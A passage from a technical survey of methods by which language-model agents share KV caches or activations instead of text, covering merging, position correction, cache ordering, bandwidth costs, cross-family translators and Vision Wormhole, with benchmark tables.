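| 4B → 8B | 85.0 | 78.0 | 85.8 | 86.0 (θ = 0.3) | 54.6 |
| 1.7B → 0.6B | 53.6 | 65.4 | 36.8 | 54.6 (θ = 0.2) | 24.6 |
| 0.6B → 1.7B | 65.4 | 53.6 | 35.0 | 66.2 (θ = 0.1) | 25.0 |

With the 8B model as sender and the 4B model as receiver, the fused cache scored higher than either model alone on all four of Khare's benchmarks. It beat the 8B model by 0.5 to 1.6 points, though choosing the best θ for each benchmark inflates these figures slightly. With the two smallest models, a plain mean of the caches scored much worse than the receiver alone, and the sender's cache by itself scored no better than guessing.

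The formula extends to n senders if the weights add up to 1, but Khare tested only pairs. If four senders and the receiver had equal weights, 80% of the fused cache would come from the senders. In the 1.7B → 0.6B pair, accuracy was already at chance when the sender's share was 80%. Four senders might do less harm than one at the same total weight, since their differences from the receiver could partly cancel out, but this is a guess.

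CacheFuse also requires all the models to read the same prompt, so that entries at the same position in each cache stand for the same token. If the senders had read different documents, the program would average entries for unrelated words. The method can therefore combine the abilities of several models, but not information from different documents.

### Passing one cache down a chain

A chain of agents avoids having to merge separate caches. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, LatentMAS, in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. All of its agents are copies of one model.

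1. The first agent processes the question and its own instructions, which fills its KV cache.
2. It then takes up to 80 latent steps, feeding its last-layer activation back in as HyLaT does. A fixed matrix first makes the activation resemble an ordinary input embedding. Every step adds one entry to the cache at each layer.
3. The second agent places the whole cache in front of its own, processes its instructions and takes its own latent steps.
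4. The remaining agents do the same, and only the last one writes text.

The cache that agent i passes on therefore consists of the cache it received, the entries for its own prompt and the entries for its latent steps. With 200-token prompts and 40 latent steps, the fourth agent starts with 720 entries from the first three. (The next section deals with the cost of this growth.)

Each agent computes its cache entries while attending to all the entries earlier agents left, so the result is one continuous sequence with its positions in order. Zou and colleagues prove that this handover is lossless, meaning that an agent behaves as it would if it received the earlier agents' outputs directly. The theorem doesn't establish whether those outputs help, and Huang and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover caches that agents computed separately.

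The measured gains depend on the model. Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, ran LatentMAS with four agents on eight benchmarks of mathematics, programming and question answering. With Qwen3-8B, the average accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 58.8% for a single agent. With a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama, it was 60.0%, and a single agent scored 70.1%. (A later section looks at an audit of whether agents use the messages they receive in LatentMAS.)

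Jin and colleagues also tested how irrelevant material affects a handover. They gave a model part of another copy's solution to a school mathematics problem, mixed with sentences from unrelated problems. With ten such sentences, accuracy was 47% when the solution was sent as text and 93% when it was sent as a cache. The receiver must have got something different in each case, perhaps because a full cache also covers the sender's prompt. The result is encouraging for caches, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the medium.

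### Joining caches that agents computed in parallel

In a chain, each agent has to wait for the one before it. Jin and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which three solvers work on the question at the same time and a selector continues from all three caches. The caches can't simply be joined end to end, because each solver's token numbering starts from the beginning.

Most current open models mark positions with *rotary position embedding*. The model splits each key and query into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When attention compares a query with a key, the rotations affect the score only through the difference between their angles, which depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The cache stores the keys after rotation.

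Suppose each position adds 10°, and solvers A and B each have a cache of three tokens, with keys at 0°, 10° and 20°. A program joins the caches in the following steps.

1. It leaves A's cache as it is.
2. It rotates each of B's keys by another 30°, three positions' worth, which puts them at 30°, 40° and 50°.
3. It copies B's values unchanged, because the model doesn't rotate values.
4. At every layer, it places B's keys and values after A's.
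5. The receiver starts its own text at the next free position, at 60°.

B's second token is now 20° from the receiver's first token, which correctly places it two positions back. Without step 2, the difference would be 50°, the same as for A's second token, and the two tokens would appear to be in the same position. With more than two caches, the program rotates each one by the total length of those before it. Jin and colleagues place the receiver's own instructions first and shift the senders' caches to come after them.

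When a selector combined three solvers, leaving out this correction lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on three benchmarks by between one and seven points. The Llama-based model's scores fell far more, and its accuracy on medical questions dropped from 77.8% to 34.7%. A method that skips the correction might therefore look acceptable on one model and fail on another.

With the correction, the three solvers and selector beat a single agent by 12.5 points on average with Qwen3-8B, and by 4.0 and 4.5 points with two larger models. It is unclear how much of the gain came from joining the caches, because four agents do more computation than one and the tests of this arrangement didn't include a vote on the three solvers' written answers.

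### Which cache goes first?

Baquero and Brito tested the effect of order on the benchmark described earlier, in which each of two senders has half the facts. In one problem, one sender learns that a "wog" is seven "wibbles" and the other that a race is 49 wibbles long. The senders take latent steps, and the receiver answers from their joined caches.

The table shows accuracy in percent when the senders took 40 latent steps. The receiver always saw the question, and the senders saw it in half of the conditions. The Qwen3-1.7B rows cover 300 problems and the other rows cover 100.

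| Model | Who saw the question | One order | Reverse order | CanonicalMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Everyone | 88.3 | 95.3 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Receiver only | 88.7 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Everyone | 76 | 84 | 83 |
| Qwen3-4B | Receiver only | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Everyone | 58 | 53 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Receiver only | 59 | 40 | 55 |

The gap between the two cache orders was six points with Qwen3-1.7B in the first experiment and seven in this larger one, and it reached 19 points with Llama-3.1-8B. The better order changed with the model and with which models were given the question, so no simple rule predicts it. Part of the gap seems to come from position, since the first cache keeps its original rotation while the second is moved to positions its sender never used. The same half of a problem also got 8.5% less attention per token when its cache came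 first.

Caches from three senders can be put in 6 orders and caches from five in 120, so testing every order soon becomes impractical, as it does with the order of a judge's candidates. Baquero and Brito's method, CanonicalMerge, instead sorts the caches by their contents.

1. At one layer roughly halfway through the model, a program computes the average length of the key vectors in the last part of each cache.
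2. It puts the cache with the longest keys first and continues in descending order. A code computed from each cache's full contents breaks any ties.
3. It joins the sorted caches with the rotary correction.

The result doesn't depend on the order in which the caches arrive. Any rule that sorts them only by their contents would ensure this, but the choice of rule can affect accuracy. When all the models were given the question, accuracy was 88% when sorting by an arbitrary code and 96% when sorting by key length. When only the receiver was given the question, the difference was too small to detect.

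CanonicalMerge came close to the better of the two orders in most rows of the table, and using it doesn't require knowing which order is better. Its largest shortfall was four points, with Llama-3.1-8B. However, a fixed order is not necessarily the best one, and the guarantee does not cover accuracy with more senders.

Duplicate messages are another problem in larger groups, where several agents may pass on the same cache. When a program joined every copy it received, accuracy fell from 93% with one copy of each half to 85% with two, 71% with three and 45% with four. Baquero and Brito avoid this by storing each distinct cache only once, which keeps accuracy at 93%. Their check recognises only exact copies, so two agents that express the same fact differently would still each add a cache.

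Merging at a later stage worked much worse. In an adaptation of PackLLM, an earlier method, the receiver ran separately on each sender's cache, and the two runs' scores for each possible next word were then combined. This method solved 50% of the problems when every model saw the question, compared with 94.7% for CanonicalMerge. Neither run has both facts, so combining their scores often fails to produce the answer.

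One control raises doubts about what the joined caches contain. When the senders took no latent steps and passed on only the caches of their prompts, the receiver got every problem wrong. But a receiver should be able to use a prompt's text from its cache, and Huang and colleagues found only a modest loss when they joined such caches in a different setup. The failure may therefore be due to some detail of Baquero and Brito's prompts or pipeline, and their other results may depend on that detail too.

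### Two facts combine, but three often don't

Baquero and Brito then split each problem into three pieces, all needed to solve it, and gave each piece to a different sender. A single agent with all the text was right 97% to 100% of the time, and an agent with any two pieces was right at most 5% of the time. The table shows accuracy in percent, with unweighted averages, for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 problems of each type.

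| Type of problem | All three caches joined at once | Two joined, then the third | One sender continues from another's cache, then a join | Chain of three senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented units | 7 | 6 | 73 | 97 |
| Relay (steps in sequence) | 6 | 6 | 41 | 32 |
| Constraints, such as ages | 3 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| Recipes | 73 | 71 | 96 | 99 |
| Discounts | 23 | 11 | 41 | 49 |
| Average | 22 | 19 | 51 | 59 |

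The first column shows the results for CanonicalMerge, which joined the three caches at once. It did well on recipes but failed almost completely on three of the other four types, even though every piece was in the receiver's cache. Joining the caches two at a time didn't help.

Accuracy improved when one sender computed its cache entries while attending to another's cache, a step that simply joining the caches leaves out. Baquero and Brito conclude that the model has to process the pieces again to combine them. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't fully prove it, because the arrangements also differ in how much computation the agents do and in which agent reads which cache.

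The chain was the most accurate arrangement on average, but at 59% it was still far behind an agent with the full text. It also scored below the mixed arrangement on the relay problems because its fixed order put the starting value last, so the order of the agents still matters in a chain.

Neither using the larger Qwen3-4B nor adding gaps or marker tokens between the caches restored accuracy. These three-sender accuracy figures all come from small models on artificial problems, so stronger models might do better. Jin and colleagues' results don't contradict these figures, because their selector only has to choose among complete attempts.

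### What agents lose by reading separately

Huang and colleagues examined whether such losses come from how separate agents build their caches. For example, a question might ask who is mayor of a person's favourite city. One agent reads that the favourite city is Lyon, and another reads who the mayor of Lyon is. Neither agent's cache can reflect the connection between these facts, because neither agent has seen both.

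Huang and colleagues simulated a pair of workers, with the first worker's documents placed before the second's. In the *blocked* condition, the second worker can't attend to the first worker's documents. The text, the positions and what the model can see when it answers are the same in every condition. The team tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions from each of two datasets, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Each question needs two paragraphs, one for each worker, and the other documents are distractors. The table shows the average change in F1 score from the blocked condition.

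| What the second worker could read from the first | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +5.6 | +6.8 |
| Only the paragraph needed for the answer | +7.6 | +6.7 |
| The same number of tokens from other paragraphs | −0.8 | −0.3 |

Blocking access thus lowered performance by 5.6 and 6.8 points, and access to the one needed paragraph recovered about all of that loss. Access to an equal amount of other text didn't help, so the benefit depends on which facts the worker can read, not on how many tokens.

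Using only the needed paragraph scored 3.6 points higher than using the full text for Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue, but in the other five combinations of model and dataset the difference could have been chance. The experimenters used the datasets' labels to find the right paragraph, which a real group would have to find without them. A worker that shares its documents before the other worker has finished reading also makes the other wait.

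Huang and colleagues' experiment also tests the rotary correction. They built the two workers' caches separately, shifted their positions and joined them. The joined caches scored 5.5 points below ordinary processing of all the text on MuSiQue and 6.1 points below it on HotpotQA. Nearly all of that gap arose because the workers had no access to each other. Separate caches and shifted positions accounted for less than a point, so the correction itself seems to do little harm in these models.

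Spending more computation on the answer may make up for some of the loss. In a small test with 25 MuSiQue questions, instructing Qwen3-8B to reason at length before answering raised its blocked score from 21.7 to 47.6, compared with 57.2 with full access. But on some artificial problems, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 89% to 41% when the other worker's documents contained a lookalike fact.

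The experiment did not test more than two workers, but this loss should be more common in larger groups. If a program divides documents evenly and at random among n workers, the chance that two necessary paragraphs go to the same worker is about 1/n. That is 50% with two workers, 20% with five and 2% with fifty. Baquero and Brito's results suggest that the loss per question might also grow when an answer needs three or more paragraphs from different workers.

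### Can a receiver learn to read several caches?

The methods described so far use models without further training, so the receiver gets an arrangement of keys and values that did not occur in its training. In *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) train a receiver to handle such an arrangement. Their method, Parallel-Synthesis, uses several workers and one synthesizer, all based on Qwen3-14B.

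1. The workers write their outputs in parallel, and a program takes the cache entries for those outputs.
2. The program rotates the keys so that every worker's output starts at the same position, just after the prompt that the workers shared.
3. A small network, the cache mapper, rescales and shifts the keys and values at each layer. Its adjustments depend on the length of the worker's output and the number of workers.
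4. The synthesizer's own prompt starts after the end of the longest output. The synthesizer uses a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of additional trained weights, and writes the final answer.

Step 2 gives the workers' caches overlapping positions, whereas Jin and colleagues' correction places the caches end to end. Attention adds up contributions from all cache entries, and the rotation is the only thing in an entry that marks its position. Swapping two workers' caches should therefore leave the answer unchanged, apart from rounding. This follows from the formulas, though Liu and colleagues say only that the design may reduce bias from order. The disadvantage is that the synthesizer can no longer use position to tell one worker's tenth word from another's.

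Liu and colleagues trained the model separately on two tasks and averaged the resulting weights. In the first, it learned to continue conversations and answer questions when earlier turns, tool results or documents arrived as separate caches. In the second, it learned to reproduce good answers that a text-based synthesizer wrote after reading three workers' outputs.

The table shows accuracy in percent. AIME is a mathematics competition. The vote uses the workers' final answers and counts a tie as wrong.

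| Benchmark (3 workers) | One worker | Vote | Text synthesis | Parallel-Synthesis | Same method without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 10.0 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 84.2 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 38.4 |
| GPQA | 31.3 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 15.2 |

Training improved the method from worse than one worker alone to as good as communicating in text. Most of the improvement came from the adapter. Without the cache mapper, accuracy was 60.0% on AIME 2024 and 88.4% on HumanEval-Plus, but it fell to 40.4% on GPQA.

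The untrained version's failure is surprising because Jin and colleagues got three solvers and a selector to work without training. The overlapping positions may partly explain the failure. An ordinary model isn't trained on text with three tokens in one position, and caches placed end to end look more like normal text. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation by comparing the two ways of assigning positions.

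Parallel-Synthesis matched or beat text synthesis on seven of nine benchmarks. Its largest lead was on AIME 2025, where it scored 46.7% and text synthesis scored 23.3%, but that set has only 30 problems. On GAIA, where agents search for information with tools, it solved 44 of 165 tasks and text synthesis solved 48. Much of its lead over voting could also be achieved with text, because the text synthesizer beat voting on most benchmarks too. The main advantage of reading caches is that the synthesizer starts its answer sooner.

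These tests provide less evidence about combining different facts, because on eight of the nine benchmarks the three workers all explored the same question. The ninth, on diagnosing database faults, divided the job among five workers. Parallel-Synthesis found the right diagnosis in 36 of 100 cases and text synthesis in 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version of Parallel-Synthesis with only the second part of the training found it in 44, so the best training for divided work may differ from the best training overall.

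The cache mapper takes the number of workers as an input, so the method can accept groups of any size. Liu and colleagues tested three and five workers on different tasks, so their results don't show how accuracy changes as workers are added. They also didn't test problems that require combining a different piece of information from each worker. Running the trained synthesizer on Baquero and Brito's three-piece problems would show whether it can learn the step that joining caches leaves out.

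## What does each added model cost when models exchange activations?

A model that receives a KV cache can skip some processing, but the cache is tens of thousands of times larger than the text it encodes. Models from different families also need learned translators to use one another's internal states. Two models exchange a few large messages and need at most two translators. Larger groups send more messages and contain more pairs of models, so the amount of data sent and the number of translators can both grow much faster than the group does.

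### How large is a KV cache?

Because a KV cache holds a key and a value for every token at every layer, each split among several heads, its size is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and for every token each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers. At the usual 2 bytes per number, the cache takes up 147,456 bytes per token, or about 147 MB for 1,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B has fewer parameters but the same layer and head counts, so its caches are just as large.

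The table compares ways of passing on 1,000 tokens that Qwen3-8B has processed.

| What the sender passes on | Size |
|---|---|
| Text | About 4 KB |
| One activation, for the last token | 8 KB |
| KV cache of one layer | 4.1 MB |
| Last-layer activations of all tokens | 8.2 MB |
| Whole KV cache | 147 MB |

### Seconds saved, megabytes sent

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, measured both sides of this tradeoff on questions whose evidence is split among several agents. Each specialist read part of the evidence and sent either short text messages or its full cache to a coordinator, which answered the question. HiddenBench has 65 questions with about four specialists each, and the HotpotQA test has 7,405 questions.

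| Test | Cache per question | Time with text | Time with caches | Exact answers with text (%) | Exact answers with caches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, Qwen3-4B | 279 MB | 3.01 s | 2.38 s | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B | 279 MB | 6.38 s | 3.35 s | 26.2 | 41.5 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 134 MB | 1.10 s | 0.36 s | 24.4 | 45.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 134 MB | 1.11 s | 0.36 s | 37.8 | 52.8 |

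By the formula, 279 MB is the cache of about 1,900 tokens, or nearly 500 per specialist.

The times are estimates, because the specialists ran one after another and the researchers calculated how long the work would take in parallel. Each test also ran on a single machine, so no caches were sent over a network. In the first row, caches saved 0.63 seconds, but sending the 279 MB over a one-gigabit connection would take 2.2 seconds. The connection would need a speed of about 3.5 gigabits per second to break even. For the other three rows, the break-even speed is between 0.7 and 1.4 gigabits per second.

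The accuracy gains are large on HotpotQA, but the 10.8-point gain in the first row could be due to chance. The experiment also capped generated text at 32 tokens, so the text messages may have been too short to hold the evidence.

Brito and Baquero also tried sending fewer caches. A verifier read the specialists' text messages and rejected the unconvincing ones, which cut the data to 146 MB per question. But running the verifier raised the estimated time to 4.47 seconds, and exact answers fell to 30.8%.

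### How the data grows with the group

In a chain such as LatentMAS, the cache grows at every handover. If every agent adds t tokens, agent i passes on i × t tokens, and the n − 1 handovers in a chain of n agents carry

t × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. An all-to-all round in which every agent sends its cache separately to every other agent carries t × n(n − 1), exactly twice as much. The table uses Qwen3-8B and 500 tokens per agent.

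| Agents | Last handover in a chain | All handovers in a chain | All-to-all round, caches | All-to-all round, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 MB | 74 MB | 147 MB | 4 KB |
| 10 | 664 MB | 3.3 GB | 6.6 GB | 180 KB |
| 50 | 3.6 GB | 90 GB | 181 GB | 4.9 MB |

On a ten-gigabit network, the all-to-all round takes about 5 seconds with ten agents and nearly two and a half minutes with fifty. Copies of one model on the same machine can avoid these transfers by reading a single stored copy of each answer's cache. For fifty agents, these caches take up 3.7 GB in total. Two-model experiments usually run on one machine, so they rarely show how long transfers take.

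### Sending fewer positions

Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, reduce what each agent adds to a LatentMAS chain by keeping the entries for the agent's latent steps but only some of the entries for its prompt.

1. For every prompt position, a program adds up the attention that the agent's latent steps gave it.
2. It keeps the positions with the highest totals and deletes the rest.
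3. It calculates which part of the deleted values no combination of the kept values could reproduce.
4. It adds a scaled version of that part to every kept value. The researchers call this step Orthogonal BackFill.

Suppose the kept values are all multiples of (1, 0) and the one deleted value is (3, 4). Combining the kept values can already produce (3, 0), so only (0, 4) is missing. If the deleted position received 10% of the attention and the kept ones 90%, the program scales (0, 4) by 10/90 and adds the result, about (0, 0.44), to each kept value. Each head's values have 128 numbers in the model that Li and colleagues used, so once a head keeps about 128 varied positions, combinations of their values can produce nearly any deleted value, and this step has little left to add.

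In tests with Qwen3-4B on nine benchmarks, the method kept 9.9% to 20.2% of the prompt entries and reduced the data sent by a factor of 4.7. Accuracy stayed close to the full cache's and was higher on several benchmarks. Backfilling did at least as well as plain deletion on all nine. But GPU memory use fell by only 8% and running time rose by up to 5%, so the method mainly helps when data transfer is the bottleneck.

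Pruning prompt entries also slows the chain's growth, but the growth stays linear. With 200-token prompts and 40 latent steps, each agent normally adds 240 entries. Keeping 15% of the prompt entries cuts that to 70, with 30 from the prompt and 40 from the latent steps. The last handover in a chain of ten then shrinks from 318 MB to 93 MB. Even deleting every prompt entry would make the handover only six times smaller.

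### Sending one layer

A sender can leave out layers instead of positions. KITE, a method from Zhang and colleagues, sends a single layer, which it chooses by checking how much the receiver's behaviour changes.

1. The last agent in the chain answers with the full cache, and a program records its last-layer activations.
2. For each layer in turn, the agent goes through the same answer again with only that layer's cache from the earlier agents.
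3. The program measures the average squared distance between the new activations and the recorded ones, and picks the layer with the smallest distance.

Choosing the layer doesn't require correct answers. The researchers chose it once per model, using 300 medical questions and 50 school mathematics problems, and kept it for all seven test benchmarks. Agents also start their latent steps at that layer and skip the layers below it, which saves computation as well as data.

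KITE sends 28 to 36 times less data than the full cache, because the models have that many layers. Inference was up to three times faster, and accuracy was up to 23.3 points higher than with the better of two other cache methods. One of those sends the full cache, and the other, KVComm (a different method from KVCOMM), sends half of the layers. On a 30-question AIME set, 23.3 points is seven questions, so the largest gain may rest on very few answers. KITE was about as accurate as a chain that exchanges text.

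Surprisingly, leaving out 35 of 36 layers can improve the result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using a single layer filters out distracting information. The receiver may also have made little use of the message in the first place, which only a control with the wrong message can test.

### Reusing caches after different instructions

The two methods above reduce the data in a message. *KVCOMM* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead shortens prefill by reusing caches with a correction. The correction estimates how the cache of a shared answer changes when the answer follows a different agent's instructions.

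1. The model computes a base cache for the shared text, as if nothing came before it.
2. For some texts, each agent also processes the text after its own instructions. A program stores how far the resulting cache is from the base cache. These stored examples are called anchors.
3. For a new text, the program finds anchors with similar token embeddings and averages their stored differences, giving closer anchors more weight.
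4. It rotates the keys to the right positions, adds the average difference to the base cache and lets the agent start writing.
5. If no anchors are similar enough, the agent processes the text normally, and the text becomes a new anchor.

The weights fall exponentially with distance. With two anchors at distances 1 and 2, the first gets 73% of the weight and the second 27%. If a number in the cache shifted by 0.10 for the first anchor and 0.30 for the second, the estimated shift is 0.15.

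The advertised speedup of about 6.7 times is the average reduction in time to first token for three agents with 1,024-token instructions and 1,024-token answers. With 64-token instructions and 128-token answers, the speedup is 2.2 times. In a chain of five agents, later agents gain more because they have more text to process.

| Agent | Time to first token, ordinary prefill | Time to first token, KVCOMM | Speedup |
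|---|---|---|---|
| First | 126 ms | 114 ms | 1.1 |
| Second | 192 ms | 38 ms | 5.1 |
| Third | 258 ms | 42 ms | 6.1 |
| Fourth | 331 ms | 48 ms | 6.9 |
| Fifth | 429 ms | 55 ms | 7.8 |

KVCOMM has little effect on the total wait. Decoding one token took about 21 ms, so a 512-token answer would take nearly 11 seconds if every token took as long as the first. For the fifth agent, KVCOMM would then shorten the time to a complete answer by about 3%.

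The method also works less often in larger groups. The table shows how often, in percent, an agent could reuse every cache it needed.

| Benchmark | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.5 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 67.6 |
| GSM8K | 79.6 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 71.0 |
| HumanEval | 87.6 | 84.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 59.4 | 40.9 | 30.7 | – |

On the first three benchmarks, accuracy with five agents matched that of ordinary prefill or was about two points lower. On AIME problems with four agents, it fell from 17.5% to 8.3%. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to the anchors taking up memory, which left the agents less room for their answers.

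With contexts of about 4,000 tokens, the system used 68.5 GB of memory for three agents and 95.1 GB for four. Moving caches to the computer's main memory took about 1.3 seconds per agent, three times as long as prefilling a 3,000-token prompt from scratch. Ye and colleagues expect better engineering to reduce this delay.

### When is text faster?

The break-even point between text and caches follows from two speeds. Suppose a cache takes b bytes per token, the connection carries B bytes per second, and the receiver prefills v tokens per second. A message of m tokens then takes mb/B seconds to send as a cache and m/v seconds to process as text. (Sending the text itself takes almost no time.) The cache is faster if

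B > b × v

The connection speed at which sending caches becomes faster than recomputing them doesn't depend on message length, because both times grow in proportion to it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model prefills about 7,000 tokens per second on an Nvidia H100 graphics card, and its caches take 131 KB per token, so the connection has to carry more than about 7.3 gigabits per second. This threshold is lower if the receiver has slower hardware or the group compresses its caches. Sending 4.7 times less data lowers it to about 1.6 gigabits per second.

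Adding agents can raise the threshold. In an all-to-all round over one shared connection, the receivers can prefill text in parallel, but the caches must be sent one after another. If every cache is sent separately to every receiver, the threshold becomes n × b × v, or 73 gigabits per second for ten agents.

This calculation assumes that the sender writes the text anyway. If the sender takes a few latent steps instead, it also saves decoding time, which favours caches.

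Dai, Xiang and Yang (2026), in *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, study whether robots that communicate by radio should send each other text or caches. In one of their examples, a robot arm asks drones for information about a package and its surroundings. The agents always produce text, so both forms are ready to send. In simulations, which form was faster depended on the available computing power and the quality of the radio link.

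The agents in that system share limited bandwidth, so sending one agent's cache slows down the others' messages. Dai and colleagues therefore choose the form of each agent's message and its share of the bandwidth together. In simulations, this gave shorter delays than using only text or only caches, but the simulations did not measure the accuracy of the answers.

### Why different families need translators

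The methods above assume copies of one model. Vectors from different model families differ in shape and meaning. The models may also split a sentence into different numbers of tokens, so the fiftieth entry in one cache may not match the fiftieth in the other.

Liu and colleagues, who developed *Vision Wormhole*, tested LatentMAS-Hybrid, a public adaptation of LatentMAS for mixed teams. In a team of Qwen and Gemma models, it solved none of 256 GSM8K problems and none of 164 programming tasks. Changing the number of latent steps didn't help, and other language models assigned extremely low probability to the text it produced. With Qwen and a model from the LFM family, it solved 12.5% to 26% of GSM8K problems, depending on the number of steps.

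A translator learns from examples how one model's activations correspond to another's. Interlat, a 2026 method, sends the last-layer activations of a whole sequence of tokens. A learned adapter converts them into vectors that the receiver can process alongside the embeddings of its own prompt.

Cache-to-Cache works on KV caches. Small trained networks read the caches of both models and compute an update, and a learned gate decides how much of the update each participating layer receives:

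new receiver cache = receiver's cache + gate × update(sender's cache, receiver's cache)

A gate near 0 leaves the layer almost unchanged. (Whether the receiver gains information from the sender this way is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

These methods usually train a separate translator for each direction between two models, so a pool of N different models in which any model may write to any other needs N(N − 1) translators. Alternatively, the models can share a message format. Each model gets one *codec*, an encoder and decoder that convert between its own representations and a standard-sized message. One model serves as the reference, and every other model needs one map into the reference model's format and one map back.

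| Models | Pairwise translators | Codecs | Maps to and from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 18 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 50 | 98 |

The shared format needs more parts than pairwise translation with two models but fewer with four, so a two-model experiment gives no reason to build it. Adding an eleventh model to a pool of ten takes 20 new translators with pairwise translation, but only one codec and two maps with the shared format.

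A fixed arrangement needs fewer translators than a pool in which any model may send activations to any other. Nine senders with one receiver need nine translators, and a chain of ten different models in which each reads all the earlier ones needs 45.

### Vision Wormhole

*Vision Wormhole*, the image-input method from the four-agent chains described earlier, uses such a shared format. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, converts an image into a series of vectors and reads them in reserved positions. Liu and colleagues write the messages into those positions.

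1. The sender reads its prompt and takes latent steps.
2. Its encoder condenses the resulting vectors into a message of 1,026 vectors with 512 numbers each, whatever the length of the prompt. At 2 bytes per number, this is about 1 MB.
3. The sender's map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, converts the message into the reference model's format.
4. The receiver's map converts the message from the reference format into the one that its own decoder expects.
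5. The receiver's decoder turns the message into adjustments to the vectors of a blank stand-in image. The receiver then reads the adjusted vectors as if it were looking at a picture.

The language models stay unchanged. Training a codec starts with a model processing a short text in the normal way. The codec then learns to make the same model produce nearly the same activation and next-token probabilities when the text arrives only through the image positions. Each codec trains with no other model involved.

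Every model encodes the same 300 texts, and a standard least-squares calculation fits the maps by matching the resulting messages. Each map contains only about 263,000 numbers.

Adding a model therefore takes little training. It takes 400 steps of two texts each, drawn from a collection of 3,000. With a collection of 90 texts, average accuracy over the nine benchmarks fell from 54.5% to 51.7% for one team and rose from 52.1% to 53.8% for another.

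Five of the six teams in the main tests alternated between two models, and one used a different model for each of the four roles. The models had between 1.6 and 4 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, SmolVLM and LFM families.

Teams that exchanged activations ran 1.69 times as fast as with text, in addition to the 6.0-point average gain in accuracy reported earlier. Running time fell in 47 of the 54 combinations of team and benchmark, and both speed and accuracy improved in 36. The accuracy gains were largest in programming, at 13.3 and 11.1 points, and varied by team. Gemma and Qwen improved from 52.7% with text to 54.5% but did worse on GSM8K and medical questions, while SmolVLM and Qwen improved from 45.2% to 52.1%.

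Liu and colleagues tested whether shorter text messages would close the gap. On 128 GSM8K problems per team, accuracy across the six teams was 68.8% with ordinary text messages, 66.3% with short ones and 77.0% with *Vision Wormhole*. The team of four different models scored 57.8%, 63.3% and 72.7%, respectively. The paper doesn't compare the method with a pairwise translator such as Interlat or Cache-to-Cache, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by using a shared format.

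The approach works only with vision-language models, and their image positions seem to matter. When Liu and colleagues trained a similar codec to write into ordinary text positions, a Qwen model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 34.4% to 27.0% on medical questions. A text-only model would therefore probably be a worse receiver even with its own codec.

Fixing the size of a message keeps the amount of data low but also limits what the message can hold. In one test, a Gemma model read a list of question-and-answer pairs and passed it to another copy of the model, which had to pick the right answer to one of the questions. The table shows accuracy in percent. Text messages were limited to 256 tokens.

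| Irrelevant pairs in the list | Text | *Vision Wormhole* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 64.4 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| 16 | 17.8 | 34.4 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 26.7 |

Text performed better on short lists, but *Vision Wormhole*'s performance fell less as the list grew. A similar limit applies with several senders, because the receiver's decoder condenses all their messages into one set of 256 vectors. This averages about 85 vectors per sender with three senders and 28 with nine.

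The largest number of parallel senders tested was three, in a separate experiment with Gemma and a larger Qwen model. Using activations, the group solved 124 of 128 GSM8K problems and 107 of 164 programming tasks, compared with 116 and 105 using text.

### What a new model version breaks

Text messages still work after a model update because the new version can read the same prompts. Translators and stored caches depend on the exact weights, so an update can make them inaccurate. The consequences below follow from how the methods work, but their size would have to be measured.

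If one model in a pool of ten changes, 18 of the 90 pairwise translators need retraining, nine in each direction. With a shared format, the operator has to retrain one codec and fit two maps. Updating the reference model might not require refitting the 18 maps that refer to it, because the new version could join as an ordinary model, with two maps fitted to messages saved from the old version.

If the model were updated, KVCOMM would have to discard its anchors and build new ones, and KITE would have to choose its layer again. Copies that exchange raw caches would all have to switch at the same time, or the old and new versions would read each other's caches as if they came from the same version. This error is easy to miss because the caches still have the right shape, so the program runs normally and only the answers get worse.

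A small update to a model may disrupt the exchange only slightly. Ye and colleagues describe an earlier system, DroidSpeak, that reuses caches between a model and a further-trained version of it. It tests in advance which layers the two versions can share and recomputes the others. An operator could run a similar test after each update and use text until new translators are ready.

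## How can one tell whether a group's activation messages carry information?

A group that exchanges activations can score well on a benchmark even if its agents ignore what the messages contain. The final agent may be able to solve the questions alone. It may also gain from the extra computation, or from having any well-formed cache in front of its own, regardless of its content. A person can read a text message and judge whether it would have helped, but researchers need experiments to find out whether an activation message did.

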